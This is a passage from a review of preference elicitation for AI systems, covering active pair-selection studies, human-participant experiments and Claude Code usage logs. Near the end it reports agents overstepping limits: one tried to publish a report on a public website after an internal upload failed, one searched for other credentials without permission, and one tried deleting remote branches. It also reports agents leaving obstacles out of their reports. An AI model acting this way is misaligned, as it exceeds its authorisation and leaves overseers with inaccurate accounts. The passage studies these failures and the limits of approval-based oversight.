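| Two responses likely to be good (DTS) | 2 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| One likely to be good, one likely to be bad (DRTS) | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
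| Best and worst of all 30 (MaxMin) | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| Large model's response against small model's (DeltaQwen) | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Melikidze and colleagues introduced two rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, that select pairs with large gaps. With these rules, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced better chat models than 60,000 random pairs, so the method can match or beat the usual ones with as little as one-sixth of the data. The advantage remains without the test that contributed most to it, a comparison of general quality. The average gain is then 0.083 for DRTS and 0.036 for random pairs.

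The saving was much smaller for reward models. They needed about 40,000 pairs to match the result of training on the full dataset without active selection.

DeltaQwen always pairs a response from a large model with one from a small model of the same family, and assumes that the large model's response is better. It uses no answers from the judge, yet it produced the best chat model and the worst reward model. A chat model can therefore improve a great deal without anyone learning much about what the judge prefers.

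InfoMax, which is close to choosing by disagreement, produced a worse chat model than random pairs did, and its reward model was not clearly better. DeltaUCB, which favors pairs with a large gap in quality, produced the best reward model, even though the judge's answer to such pairs is often predictable. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that these pairs give a less noisy training signal than close comparisons.

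The method reduces the number of judgements but not the computing time, since 30 models still have to respond to every prompt. In these experiments, the judge had even scored all the responses in advance so that Melikidze and colleagues could compare many rules.

### When close comparisons are worth asking about

A reward model may have to rank responses that are close in quality, and training on pairs with large gaps does little to prepare it for this. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, aim to predict the winner of every pair in a collection, including the close ones. For each pair, their learner keeps a range of plausible values for the difference in reward between the two responses. If the whole range is above or below zero, it already identifies the winner, however wide it is. Otherwise, the learner calculates how far the range would have to shrink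 to exclude zero. It then asks about the pair for which this *remaining uncertainty* is largest.

In the three-pair example, suppose each range runs from the lowest to the highest of the three estimates. The difference in reward is then between −0.08 and 0.08 for pair A, between 2.6 and 3.5 for B, and between −1.4 and 2.2 for C. The remaining uncertainty is 0.08 for A and 1.4 for C, while B is settled, so the learner asks about C.

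Zhao and Jun show how many answers this can save when some pairs are much closer than others. Suppose there are 100 unrelated pairs, and the rewards differ by 1 in 99 of them and by 0.1 in the last. The number of noisy answers needed to find the winner grows with the inverse square of the difference, so the last pair needs about 100 times as many as each of the others. A learner that aims for equally precise estimates gives every pair roughly as many answers as the hardest one needs, or about 10,000 in total, ignoring constants and logarithms. A learner that chooses pairs by remaining uncertainty stops asking about the easy ones and needs about 200.

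They also prove a guarantee for a second, more complex algorithm. The number of answers the algorithm needs depends on how close the pairs in the actual problem are, whereas earlier guarantees covered only the worst case. If no preference is too lopsided, the main term in this number is within a constant factor of the minimum for any method.

Zhao and Jun tested the simpler rule on stored labels from a dataset collected by the AI company Anthropic. Averaged over 50 runs, it predicted unseen labels better than five alternatives, including random choice. Its reward models also tended to pick better responses from sets of eight, according to two automated judges. Some of these advantages were within the margin of error.

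The stored data give each pair one fixed label, so the learner could not ask again about a close pair, although the theory assumes it can. Zhao and Jun also leave open whether a more accurate reward model leads to a better language model.

A close comparison also isn't always worth settling. If an overseer prefers one of two replies 52% of the time, identifying that reply with 95% confidence takes about 2,400 independent answers. For most purposes, choosing the other reply would do little harm.

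### Where the responses come from

Choosing pairs with large score gaps doesn't always help. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that first picks the prompts on which the model's responses are least predictable, and then the response pairs with the largest difference in DPO score. It used four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, trained on data about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. Training was online, so each model wrote all the responses itself.

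The main measure was the win rate, or how often a judge preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's. For the largest model, random pairs did better with all three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 as judge:

| Judge | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |

Selection also took about 20 times as long, at 181 seconds per round of questions and training instead of 9.

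The source of the responses may explain much of the conflict with Melikidze and colleagues. Thirty models of very different ability will produce some clear contrasts for most prompts, and a random pair often misses them. One model's responses to the same prompt are usually more alike, so even the largest gap may be small. But the studies also predict the gap differently, with Oh and colleagues using the model's own DPO scores and Melikidze and colleagues using separate reward models trained on the judge's answers.

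Selection can still help when one model writes all the responses, if the learner chooses the right prompts. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) generate five responses to each prompt and use a reward model to estimate the probability that each response would beat each of the others. The variance of these probabilities is the prompt's *preference variance*. It ranges from zero, when both responses in every pair are equally likely to win, to 0.25, when every pair has a certain winner. If four responses are equally good and the fifth is far worse, it is 0.1, because only four of the ten pairs have a clear winner.

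Guo and colleagues prove that a prompt with low preference variance can change the model only slightly during DPO training. High variance makes a larger change possible but doesn't guarantee a useful one. They compared models trained on the half of the prompts with the highest variance with models trained on a random half. On a standard test that corrects for response length, the high-variance half gave win rates that were higher by 1.3 and 2.6 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of prompts, and by 0.2 and 3.4 points for Mistral 7B. Choosing by variance also worked better than choosing the prompts with the largest gap between any two responses.

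These gains are modest and require a good reward model before selection begins. If one has to be trained first, the labels it needs would reduce the saving.

### How much the model has left to learn

If the starting model is already strong, selection may have little room to improve it. In *CoAct*, Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) gave each method 300 answers from GPT-5 in each of four rounds. The table shows the percentage of problems solved before training, after training with random selection, and after training with the best of three standard selection rules.

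| Model and task | Before training | Random | Best standard rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, school maths | 23.5% | 34.6% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, school maths | 88.4% | 93.6% | 94.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, competition maths | 69.2% | 70.9% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, physics | 35.9% | 44.1% | 52.5% |
| Llama3-8B, competition maths | 4.6% | 12.1% | 13.1% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that selection matters more when the model has substantial room to improve. Qwen3-4B's results in physics suggest that this room depends on the task as well as on the model's general strength. But a very weak model may also gain little from selection, as Llama3-8B did in competition maths. Similarly, in the simulated running task, selection helped most with a moderate number of initial answers.

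Poor estimates of uncertainty can also make a good rule look useless. *RewardUQ* (2026) finds that most earlier researchers started their reward models from general-purpose language models and could have done better by starting from models already tuned to predict rewards. Oh and colleagues tested only one active rule, so their result doesn't show that every such rule would fail. In *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026), most of the competing rules did best mainly in conditions that suited their biases.

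### When the win rate is misleading

A model's win rate can rise even when the model hasn't improved. In one experiment, Oh and colleagues trained the small model Gemma-2B with a safety reward model as judge. By step 500, Gemma-2B's win rate had risen above 70%, but it gave an empty response to all 16 prompts they examined. They therefore also measured each model's accuracy on seven standard tests.

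Selecting pairs sometimes seemed to prevent such a collapse. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B for harmlessness with this judge, its accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points with random pairs and stayed almost the same with selected ones. They suggest that selection may help stabilize fragile training.

Their other results make this less convincing. When they trained Llama 3.2 3B on general instructions with a weaker judge, accuracy fell by 9.4 points with selected pairs and rose by 1.1 with random ones. Each average covers only three runs, and results varied widely between them, so one collapsed run could account for either difference.

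### Choosing from a pool and writing a new question

In all these experiments, the learner chooses among responses that models generated in the ordinary way, but Gold's learner can ask about any example, including cases that have never come up.

Xu and colleagues' full method creates new questions modelled on ones the learner has already answered correctly. In a version without other automatically labelled data, adding these questions raised Llama3-8B's score in school maths from 36.4% to 39.9%. The learner generates eight answers to each new question and treats the most common one as correct. Because it never asks the judge about these questions, they give it more practice but no new information about what the judge prefers.

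Choosing which items in a pool to label can reduce the number of labels a learner needs, but it can't identify anything that labels for the whole pool wouldn't. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* reaches a similar conclusion for a learner with a fixed set of recorded behaviour. Choosing which rewards to label can reduce only the part of the learner's possible loss that comes from uncertainty about the reward.

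Guo and colleagues trained a model on the 10% of prompts with the highest preference variance, and it reached a win rate of 37.0%. A model trained on the full dataset never exceeded 36.5%. This doesn't contradict the previous point, because the full dataset contains the same 10%, so its labels reveal at least as much about the judge's preferences. If the difference is real, the smaller set must have helped by making training more effective.

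### Replacing people with a judge

An automated judge doesn't get tired, so these experiments leave out the effect of fatigue on later answers. Near-ties also probably take a person more effort than pairs with an obvious winner, so a rule that selects more of them could take more of the overseer's time even if it needs fewer labels.

People can also misunderstand what they see. Christiano and colleagues compared human answers with simulated ones that always favoured the clip with the higher true score. In the robot tasks, human answers ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful. The exception was one task where human answers worked better because the instructions asked people to favour robots that stayed upright. In most Atari games, human answers were about as useful as simulated ones or slightly less so. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human error, inconsistency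 between workers and an uneven pace of work may have contributed to the gap. In one game, the agent never got past the first level with human feedback, perhaps because the short clips were confusing.

When several people are available, the learner can also choose whom to ask. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats this as part of the same design problem, since some people know more about a question than others. An experiment with a single automated judge can't test that choice.

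Readers may not even be able to tell whether stored answers came from people. Guo and colleagues describe the labels in UltraFeedback, the dataset behind their 10% result, as human annotations, but Melikidze and colleagues describe the dataset as synthetic, with a language model as the judge.

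## Experiments with people answering

Experiments with real participants test whether questions that work well in theory or with an automated judge also work with people, and measure how much effort people spend answering them.

### Language models that interview users

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 question people for five minutes and then predict their decisions. Each of the 388 participants worked on one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which strings of text look like valid email addresses. GPT-4 asked some groups open questions, asked others yes-or-no questions, and invented cases for others to judge. Other participants instead spent up to five minutes writing down their preferences. For articles, two further groups labelled existing news stories,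 which the researchers picked at random for one group and for variety for the other.

Everyone then judged a set of new cases. Li and colleagues measured how much probability GPT-4 gave to each person's verdicts, and how quickly that probability rose during the five minutes. Questions did better than written instructions in 7 of 10 comparisons on a measure that combines accuracy and speed. Yes-or-no questions did better on all three subjects, although the study was too small to confirm the advantage for moral judgements. Participants generally found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing instructions, and often less so.

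For articles, questions also did better than labelling news stories, and open questions did best. Labels include refusals, so refusals alone can't explain this advantage. It may come from GPT-4's choice of questions or from the longer answers that open questions allow.

Participants left things out of the instructions they wrote. Those who described their taste in articles rated how well they had covered it 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the new cases and 3.9 afterwards. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com or co.uk", but later accepted "user@domain.edu". For email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with written instructions than with no information about the participant, though this could be chance. Participants also reported that the questions raised issues they had not considered, especially about stealing and email addresses, where unusual cases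 are hard to anticipate.

The questions did not appear to change people's preferences. Participants whom GPT-4 had questioned gave much the same verdicts on the new cases as those who wrote instructions instead. However, comparing group averages would miss an effect that pushed people in opposite directions.

Li and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4 playing invented people. For articles and email addresses, the methods that worked well with these simulated users generally also worked well with real participants, but this did not hold for moral judgements. Some later work has nevertheless relied on simulation. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) tests a trained questioner on a program that looks up its answers in a stored profile. *TO-GATE* (2025) uses conversations generated by GPT-4 and acknowledges that real ones could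 differ slightly.

M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained a model with simulated users and then tested it with people. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each and rewrote the rest as a short request. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, asked a simulated user about the missing details and was rewarded during training for the share it recovered. With one question per missing detail, training raised this share from 28% to 78%. When the model could not ask anything, it recovered about 15% before training and 14% after, so the gain came from better questions rather than better guesses.

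Seventy-six people completed 456 sessions. In each session, a participant saw a photograph, described it and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. An image generator then tried to reproduce the photograph from the resulting description. The trained model produced closer matches than the untrained one, with fewer questions and in less time. Time is worth measuring separately from the number of questions, because the trained model's questions to simulated users had been 22 to 37 words longer.

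These participants could see the right answer. Someone looking at a red car can easily say what colour it should be, whereas an overseer may not yet know how much they care about a hotel's location. The experiment shows that training helps a model elicit a target that people already know.

People may also prefer not to be asked anything. In *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026), US participants compared a direct answer with a clarifying question and with a question meant to stimulate their curiosity, and most often preferred the direct answer. They were most open to questions about personal dilemmas and about creative work or research. But they judged only the first response, so they never saw whether a question would have led to a better answer.

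### How questions affect checking

Answering questions can make people less careful when they check the result. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. Each decision had three fixed requirements and left three matters of taste open. Half the participants answered two questions about their taste before receiving a recommendation, and the other half received a recommendation immediately.

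Each person received three recommendations. One met all the requirements, and the other two each broke one. For example, a participant needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant asked whether they wanted to install it themselves and followed their answer, but then recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing a recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
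| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Recommendations followed by a request based on taste | 19% | 11% |
| Feeling that the assistant understood what mattered (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |

The questions helped the assistant match people's tastes, and participants rated the extra effort of answering them at only 2.8 out of 7. But participants also accepted 52% of flawed recommendations with the questions, compared with 39% without them. At these rates, questions would have to prevent a quarter of all flaws to keep the number of accepted flaws the same. Zheng and colleagues fixed the number of flaws in advance, so their experiment doesn't show whether questions would prevent that many.

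Participants were most likely to miss a flaw in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of recommendations with such a flaw, compared with 43% when the flaw was elsewhere. A conversation about installation may make people feel that installation is settled, or they may look less closely at a paragraph because it follows the choice they just made. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but in either case Zheng and colleagues suggest that an assistant should check its own work especially carefully on the topics it has asked about.

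### Robot questions that are easy to answer

Robotics researchers often ask people to compare two movements, because movements can be hard to demonstrate or score numerically. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) developed a method that creates pairs of driving manoeuvres for people to compare. It chooses the pair whose answer should rule out the largest volume of possible reward functions, much as Amin and Singh's learner chose environments. In simulations it learned faster than methods that did not choose their questions, and the researchers then tried it with people.

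People's answers can be hard to interpret. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), ten people answered 150 comparisons. Most had similar driving preferences, but one preferred collisions to leaving the road, and another saw some collisions as near misses that were acceptable for the sake of speed. A learner that receives only their choices can't distinguish an unusual preference from a different interpretation of the animation.

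In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) found a flaw in choosing questions by volume, meaning by how much of the range of possible preferences the answer is expected to rule out. Suppose a robot is learning how fast someone wants it to move, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be ideal. Asking the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 divides the possibilities in half, but the person can barely see the difference. Under the usual model of noisy choices, a question comparing two identical movements even gets the highest possible score, although the answer reveals nothing.

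They propose choosing questions by expected information instead, which accounts for the person's uncertainty as well as the robot's:

information = robot's uncertainty about the answer − person's average uncertainty when answering

Two questions that divide the range of speeds at the same point can give very different amounts of information. Suppose an option loses one unit of value for each metre per second between its speed and the person's ideal, and the person chooses according to the noisy formula from earlier sections with β equal to 1. Someone whose ideal speed is 2 picks 4.9 over 5.1 only 55% of the time, but picks 2.5 over 7.5 more than 99% of the time. Both questions divide the range at 5, but on average the first gives about 0.007 bits of information and the second about 0.74. One bit is the information in a perfectly reliable answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question.

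Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules with 15 people on two simulated tasks, driving a car and tossing an object into baskets, and with 12 people on a physical robot arm. For each task, participants answered 15 questions from each rule in a random order. Participants found the questions chosen for information easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they less often reported that they couldn't tell the options apart, and they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from these questions.

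Nobody knows a real participant's exact reward function, so the researchers could count wrong answers only with simulated users. Choosing questions by information led to fewer wrong answers than choosing them by volume, especially among the early questions. Allowing users to answer "About Equal" reduced wrong answers further.

The robot eventually runs out of easy questions. If it already knows that the ideal speed is between 4.9 and 5.1, it can narrow the range further only by asking questions on which the person is nearly indifferent. Even when choosing between 2.5 and 7.5, the person now gives the better answer at most 55% of the time. In this example the robot can stop, since a speed of 5 is wrong by at most 0.1, and Bıyık and colleagues likewise end the questions once none is worth asking. But some close comparisons matter. An overseer may be torn between a cheap supplier and a safe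 one because price and safety are both important, and then the assistant needs an answer that the overseer finds hard to give.

To learn from good questions, a robot also needs a suitable model of the answers. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020), a robot with a flexible reward model predicted 74% of participants' later choices when it had chosen its own questions and 62% when the questions were random. A robot that chose its questions but used a simpler, linear reward model also predicted 62%.

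### Telling people what the robot is unsure about

A robot can make a question easier by explaining its purpose. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) asked 12 people to teach a simulated robot to carry a mug of coffee. The participants' goals were to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from both a laptop and a person. The robot did not know how much one goal mattered, either staying away from the laptop or staying away from the person. It asked for ten comparisons per task.

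In some conditions, the robot discarded its unreliable beliefs about the neglected distance, so its questions focused on that distance. In some, it told participants which distance it was unsure about and asked them to focus on it. Each change improved the reward the robot learned, and the two together improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. Telling participants what the robot was unsure about also lowered the workload they reported, but discarding the beliefs did not.

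But when people focus on one distance, the robot doesn't learn how they weigh it against everything else. One participant said they liked balancing the features themselves. In simulations with one neglected feature, the benefit of focused answers peaked after a few questions and then declined, because the robot kept learning about that feature but learned nothing about its importance relative to the others.

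Merker and colleagues also compared the effort of answering with the effort of demonstrating. In an earlier experiment, 12 other people had physically guided a robot's arm. They rated the physical demand at 31.7 on a standard workload questionnaire, compared with 3.8 for people who answered comparisons. Without physical demand, the workload scores were 22.7 for guiding and 20.1 for answering. That difference could easily be chance, so the experiment found no clear saving in mental effort.

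### What people say they would choose

Questions about hypothetical cases can reveal preferences that no record contains, such as a preference about the 400-dollar claim that nobody has ever submitted. This works only if people know what they would do. Economists have tested this by comparing what people say they would pay for something with what they pay when real money is at stake. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2019), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, call the difference *hypothetical bias*.

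*Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, a meta-analysis of 462 observations from 87 studies of economic value, finds that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of two. Other meta-analyses put the factor between 1.35 and about 3. The 1.35 figure is a median, and a few of the studies behind it found much larger gaps than the rest.

An assistant could learn a correct ranking from such answers and still spend too much. Suppose an overseer says a direct flight is worth an extra 100 dollars to them and a window seat 40, but would actually pay only 50 and 20. The direct flight ranks first either way, but an assistant that believes the stated amounts would pay 80 dollars extra for it, which the overseer would not. Halving every answer would solve the problem if the exaggeration were always twofold, but the range of results suggests it isn't.

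The gap may be smaller when people expect their answers to have consequences. Quality Assurance Magazine's *consumer spending surveys may not tell real story* describes a meta-analysis by the economists Penn and Hu, in which stressing the importance of honest answers reduced the gap between hypothetical and real spending by 95%. Penn notes that some earlier studies had cast doubt on such remedies. An overseer whose answer will determine what an assistant buys has a stronger reason to think carefully than someone filling in a survey. The studies measure how much people would pay, so they don't give an error rate for approvals or comparisons.

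### How wording changes answers

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, changed only the wording of a comparison. Participants watched pairs of clips showing short routes in a driving game. Each move subtracted one point, a coin added one, and reaching the destination added 50. Sometimes one route earned more points within the clip, while the other left the vehicle better placed to reach the destination.

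Nine people answered each version of the question. Compared with "Which path do you prefer?", asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" shifted answers slightly towards routes that earned more points within the clip. Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" had no statistically significant effect. Everyone had learned the same scoring rules, so the wording changed how people applied a goal the researchers had fixed. This differs from an overseer forming a preference while answering.

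In a second game with random tunnels, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked ten people which path they preferred "to start with", to draw attention to where the vehicle ended up. The clearest shift, which the researchers had not intended, was towards judging the quality of the driver's decisions.

In another experiment, the researchers taught people a demanding way to evaluate routes and then asked them about a different game. The participants' answers moved no closer to the method they had learned. These participants also reported more trouble concentrating than people who had learned a simpler method, and the researchers suspect fatigue.

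Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite research in which people changed their answers because they believed the answers would train an AI system. The changed answers are a worse guide to how people themselves behave, but perhaps a better guide to how they want the system to behave. For example, an overseer who sometimes exceeds their own spending limit may still want an assistant to respect it.

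The order of questions may also matter, as in the research on people's values that Armstrong and Mindermann cite. Experimenters usually randomise the order or balance it across participants, so that it favours no condition. An assistant with a single overseer can't do that. It also chooses each question based on earlier answers, so an early misunderstanding may affect which questions the overseer sees.

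### Mistakes in records of behaviour

Real purchases, which studies of hypothetical bias treat as the standard, can also misrepresent what people want. An overseer may take the 7:10 train every week out of habit, book the first hotel on a list because a meeting is about to start, or choose a connecting flight because the direct one is full. A learner that ignores these reasons may infer that the overseer likes early trains, that particular hotel and long journeys.

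Demonstrations have similar problems. Merker and colleagues describe someone teaching a robot to carry a knife through a kitchen. The person may concentrate on avoiding the stove and forget to keep the blade away from other people. A robot that treats every movement as deliberate would then give too little weight to people's safety. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019), participants needed time to get used to controlling a robot from a keyboard. Clumsy movements in such a demonstration may reflect the controls rather than the person's wishes.

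Answers and records go wrong for different reasons, so a conflict between them is informative. For example, an overseer might say a direct flight is worth 100 dollars more to them, but have taken three connecting flights that each saved 60 dollars. They may have overstated the value, or the direct flights may have been full. The assistant can first check whether the direct flights had seats, then ask only about trips where the overseer had both options.

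### Short studies and long oversight

An overseer may answer an assistant's questions for months, while most of these experiments are very short. Li and colleagues limited their interviews to five minutes, and the typical participant of Zheng and colleagues finished the study in 17 minutes. A five-minute interview every working day for six months would add up to about eleven hours. Over that time, people might get faster at answering, or they might start approving whatever the assistant suggests. The fall in checking after two questions could grow or disappear.

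Researchers also try to keep fatigue out of their experiments. *CRED* (2026), a robot study with 25 participants, used six comparisons per task and only three conditions to avoid tiring people. This makes the comparison between methods fair, but it removes an effect that could determine which method works best over a long period.

Paid participants also have different incentives from an overseer. Zheng and colleagues recruited people with approval ratings above 99% on earlier studies and paid a bonus to those who passed attention checks. An overseer faces no such checks but has to deal with the consequences of the assistant's mistakes. These differences could make an overseer less careful or more careful than a participant.

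Many experiments also assign the goal, such as matching a photograph or keeping a mug away from a laptop. This lets researchers measure accuracy, but it prevents preferences from changing. Li and colleagues studied people's own preferences, but compared the predictions with judgments that participants gave minutes later. Participants might have disagreed with those judgments after living with the results.

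*Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) comes closer to ordinary use. Three people used a system for their own tasks over three days, in at least six sessions of 25 minutes or more. They had already taken part in a single-session study, which suggested that reactions to questions varied more between people than between tasks, and that people developed preferences about how the system should question them. An assistant may therefore have to learn how to question each overseer as well as what they want. A three-day study of three people can't show how attention changes over months. Researchers could measure this by planting known flaws in an assistant's work throughout that period, as Zheng and colleagues did for three tasks, and checking whether overseers still catch them.

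## Records from AI systems in use

Experiments with people usually last minutes, but some people work with an AI agent for much of the week. Anthropic found that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Logs from such agents show how often the agent asked the user something and how often the user stepped in. These logs cover far more people than any experiment, but they record users' answers, which may differ from what the users wanted.

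### When a coding agent stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 500,000 Claude Code sessions. It divided them into turns, each beginning when the agent starts working and ending when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Users also interrupted more often on harder tasks, but less often than the agent stopped to ask.

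The table shows the most common reasons for each kind of stop.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To give technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | The user had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
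| To get passwords or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | The user changed the requirements | 5% |

Up to 48% of the agent's stops were about what the user wanted, counting every choice of approaches, though some of those choices were probably technical matters on which the user had no preference. The user's corrections are closer to Gold's telling than to request, because the user offers them without being asked.

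Claude itself sorted the stops into these categories. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. To check that, researchers would need to know what would have happened if the agent had carried on.

Users supervise the agent differently as they gain experience. New users let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that people stop approving each step and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks. People who reach 750 sessions have chosen to keep using the agent, so the comparison may leave out those who trusted it least.

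Results can improve even when people intervene less. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

### Asking what is wanted and asking for permission

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told the agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel versions of a program). The agent tried to delete branches on a remote server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

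The agent could have asked, "Only the local branches, or the remote ones too?" The answer would have made clear what the user wanted and helped with similar requests later. If the agent had requested permission instead, it would have shown the delete command and asked whether to run it.

A permission request has the form of a membership query because the user answers yes or no about a single case. But its purpose is to stop harmful actions, and only the question about local and remote branches is designed to teach the agent a preference. When Claude Code asks for manual approval, it does so because of the type of action, whether or not it is uncertain about the user's wishes. A user who says yes may not have noticed which branches the command would delete.

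According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval. If an agent knows only these rates, the answer to a permission prompt gives it at most 0.19 bits of information on average, and the answer to a plan at most 0.96 bits. Rejected plans also provide the negative examples that a text lacks.

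By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had avoided some prompts by creating a rule that approves a whole class of commands in advance. Some rules allow every command, and many more allow anything written in a language such as Python, which is almost as broad. These users have in effect answered yes to one of Angluin's subset queries, "Would you approve every command of this kind?", probably without considering everything the set contains. An agent that treated the rule as a statement of preference would over-generalise.

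### Two explanations for near-universal approval

Suppose 3 of every 100 requests are bad and the user rejects exactly those three. The approval rate is 97%, and no bad actions go ahead. If 20 of every 100 are bad and the user notices and rejects only three of them, the approval rate is still 97%, but 17 bad actions go ahead.

The approval rate is even less informative when bad requests are rare. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who catches all the dangerous ones has an approval rate only 0.1 percentage points lower than a user who catches none. Anthropic's figure rose from 93% to 97%, which could reflect better requests, less attention or a different mix of users.

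To separate the explanations, researchers need to know which requests users should have refused. They could ask a careful second reviewer to judge a sample of approved requests, or check how often users later undo what they approved. They could also plant a bad request and see whether the user catches it.

Anthropic did the last of these with 1,053 paid testers. During each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

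This is strong evidence that people approve without paying attention, and it is consistent with repeated prompts reducing attention. At a catch rate of 5%, under the ask-or-act rule, a prompt that costs one dollar is justified only if the expected loss is more than 20 dollars. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. The testers were also not working on their own projects, where a mistake would have had consequences for them.

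Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in which an automated check replaced the user's approval. But users had chosen their own settings, so people doing riskier work may have been more likely to keep manual approval. An AI model graded the harm and judged what users had asked for, without a record of what they wanted.

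### Replacing most confirmations with an automated check

In August 2026 Anthropic made this automated check, called auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans. A second model examines proposed actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions manually again.

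Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. Anthropic ran the study on its own product and used the result to justify the new default, but the gap between 89% and 13.6% is large.

The automated check still has to determine what the user has agreed to. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent exceeded what the user had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it treated an earlier approval of a similar action as permission for the new one, which is another case of over-generalising from approvals.

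Cursor, which makes another coding tool, offers a similar mode and reports that the mode interrupts users in only about 7% of chats. That is a low burden on users, but the figure doesn't show whether the mode interrupts them at the right times.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps, again on several paid plans. The assistant in those apps no longer asks the user to confirm each action, and the automated check determines which actions are too risky. The evidence for the change came from programming, where people can test the work and often undo it, but sent messages and completed purchases are harder to undo.

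An assistant could limit the burden by asking only before irreversible actions. In a sample of about a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the user would get about one question per 125 actions. But nearly half of the sample came from software engineering, and an assistant that mainly sends messages and buys things would have to ask far more often.

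Some users already decide how closely to check an agent's work by who would bear the consequences. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his own code but goes back to checking each review himself when the agent reviews a colleague's code for him.

### Obstacles that the user doesn't hear about

An agent that can't find a file or log in to a system has a good reason to ask. About a third of Claude Code's stops were to get diagnostic information, test results or access.

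At other times, agents look for a way around the obstacle. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public website. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next. In another case, an agent had trouble logging in and searched for other credentials without asking whether it could use them.

An agent can also finish its work and not mention the obstacle in its report. As with the installation log that Lang and colleagues describe, the user may approve the result because it looks complete. Logs show how many questions an agent asked, but not how many it should have asked and didn't.

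### A schedule for reducing review

A medical pilot in Utah shows how an overseer can reduce the burden of review in stages. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the state has allowed an AI system from Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne. The physicians judge whether treatment is safe rather than what someone prefers, but setting the review schedule involves the same tradeoff between missed errors and reviewers' time.

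The table combines the schedule in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) with the errors each stage could catch.

| Stage | Review | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
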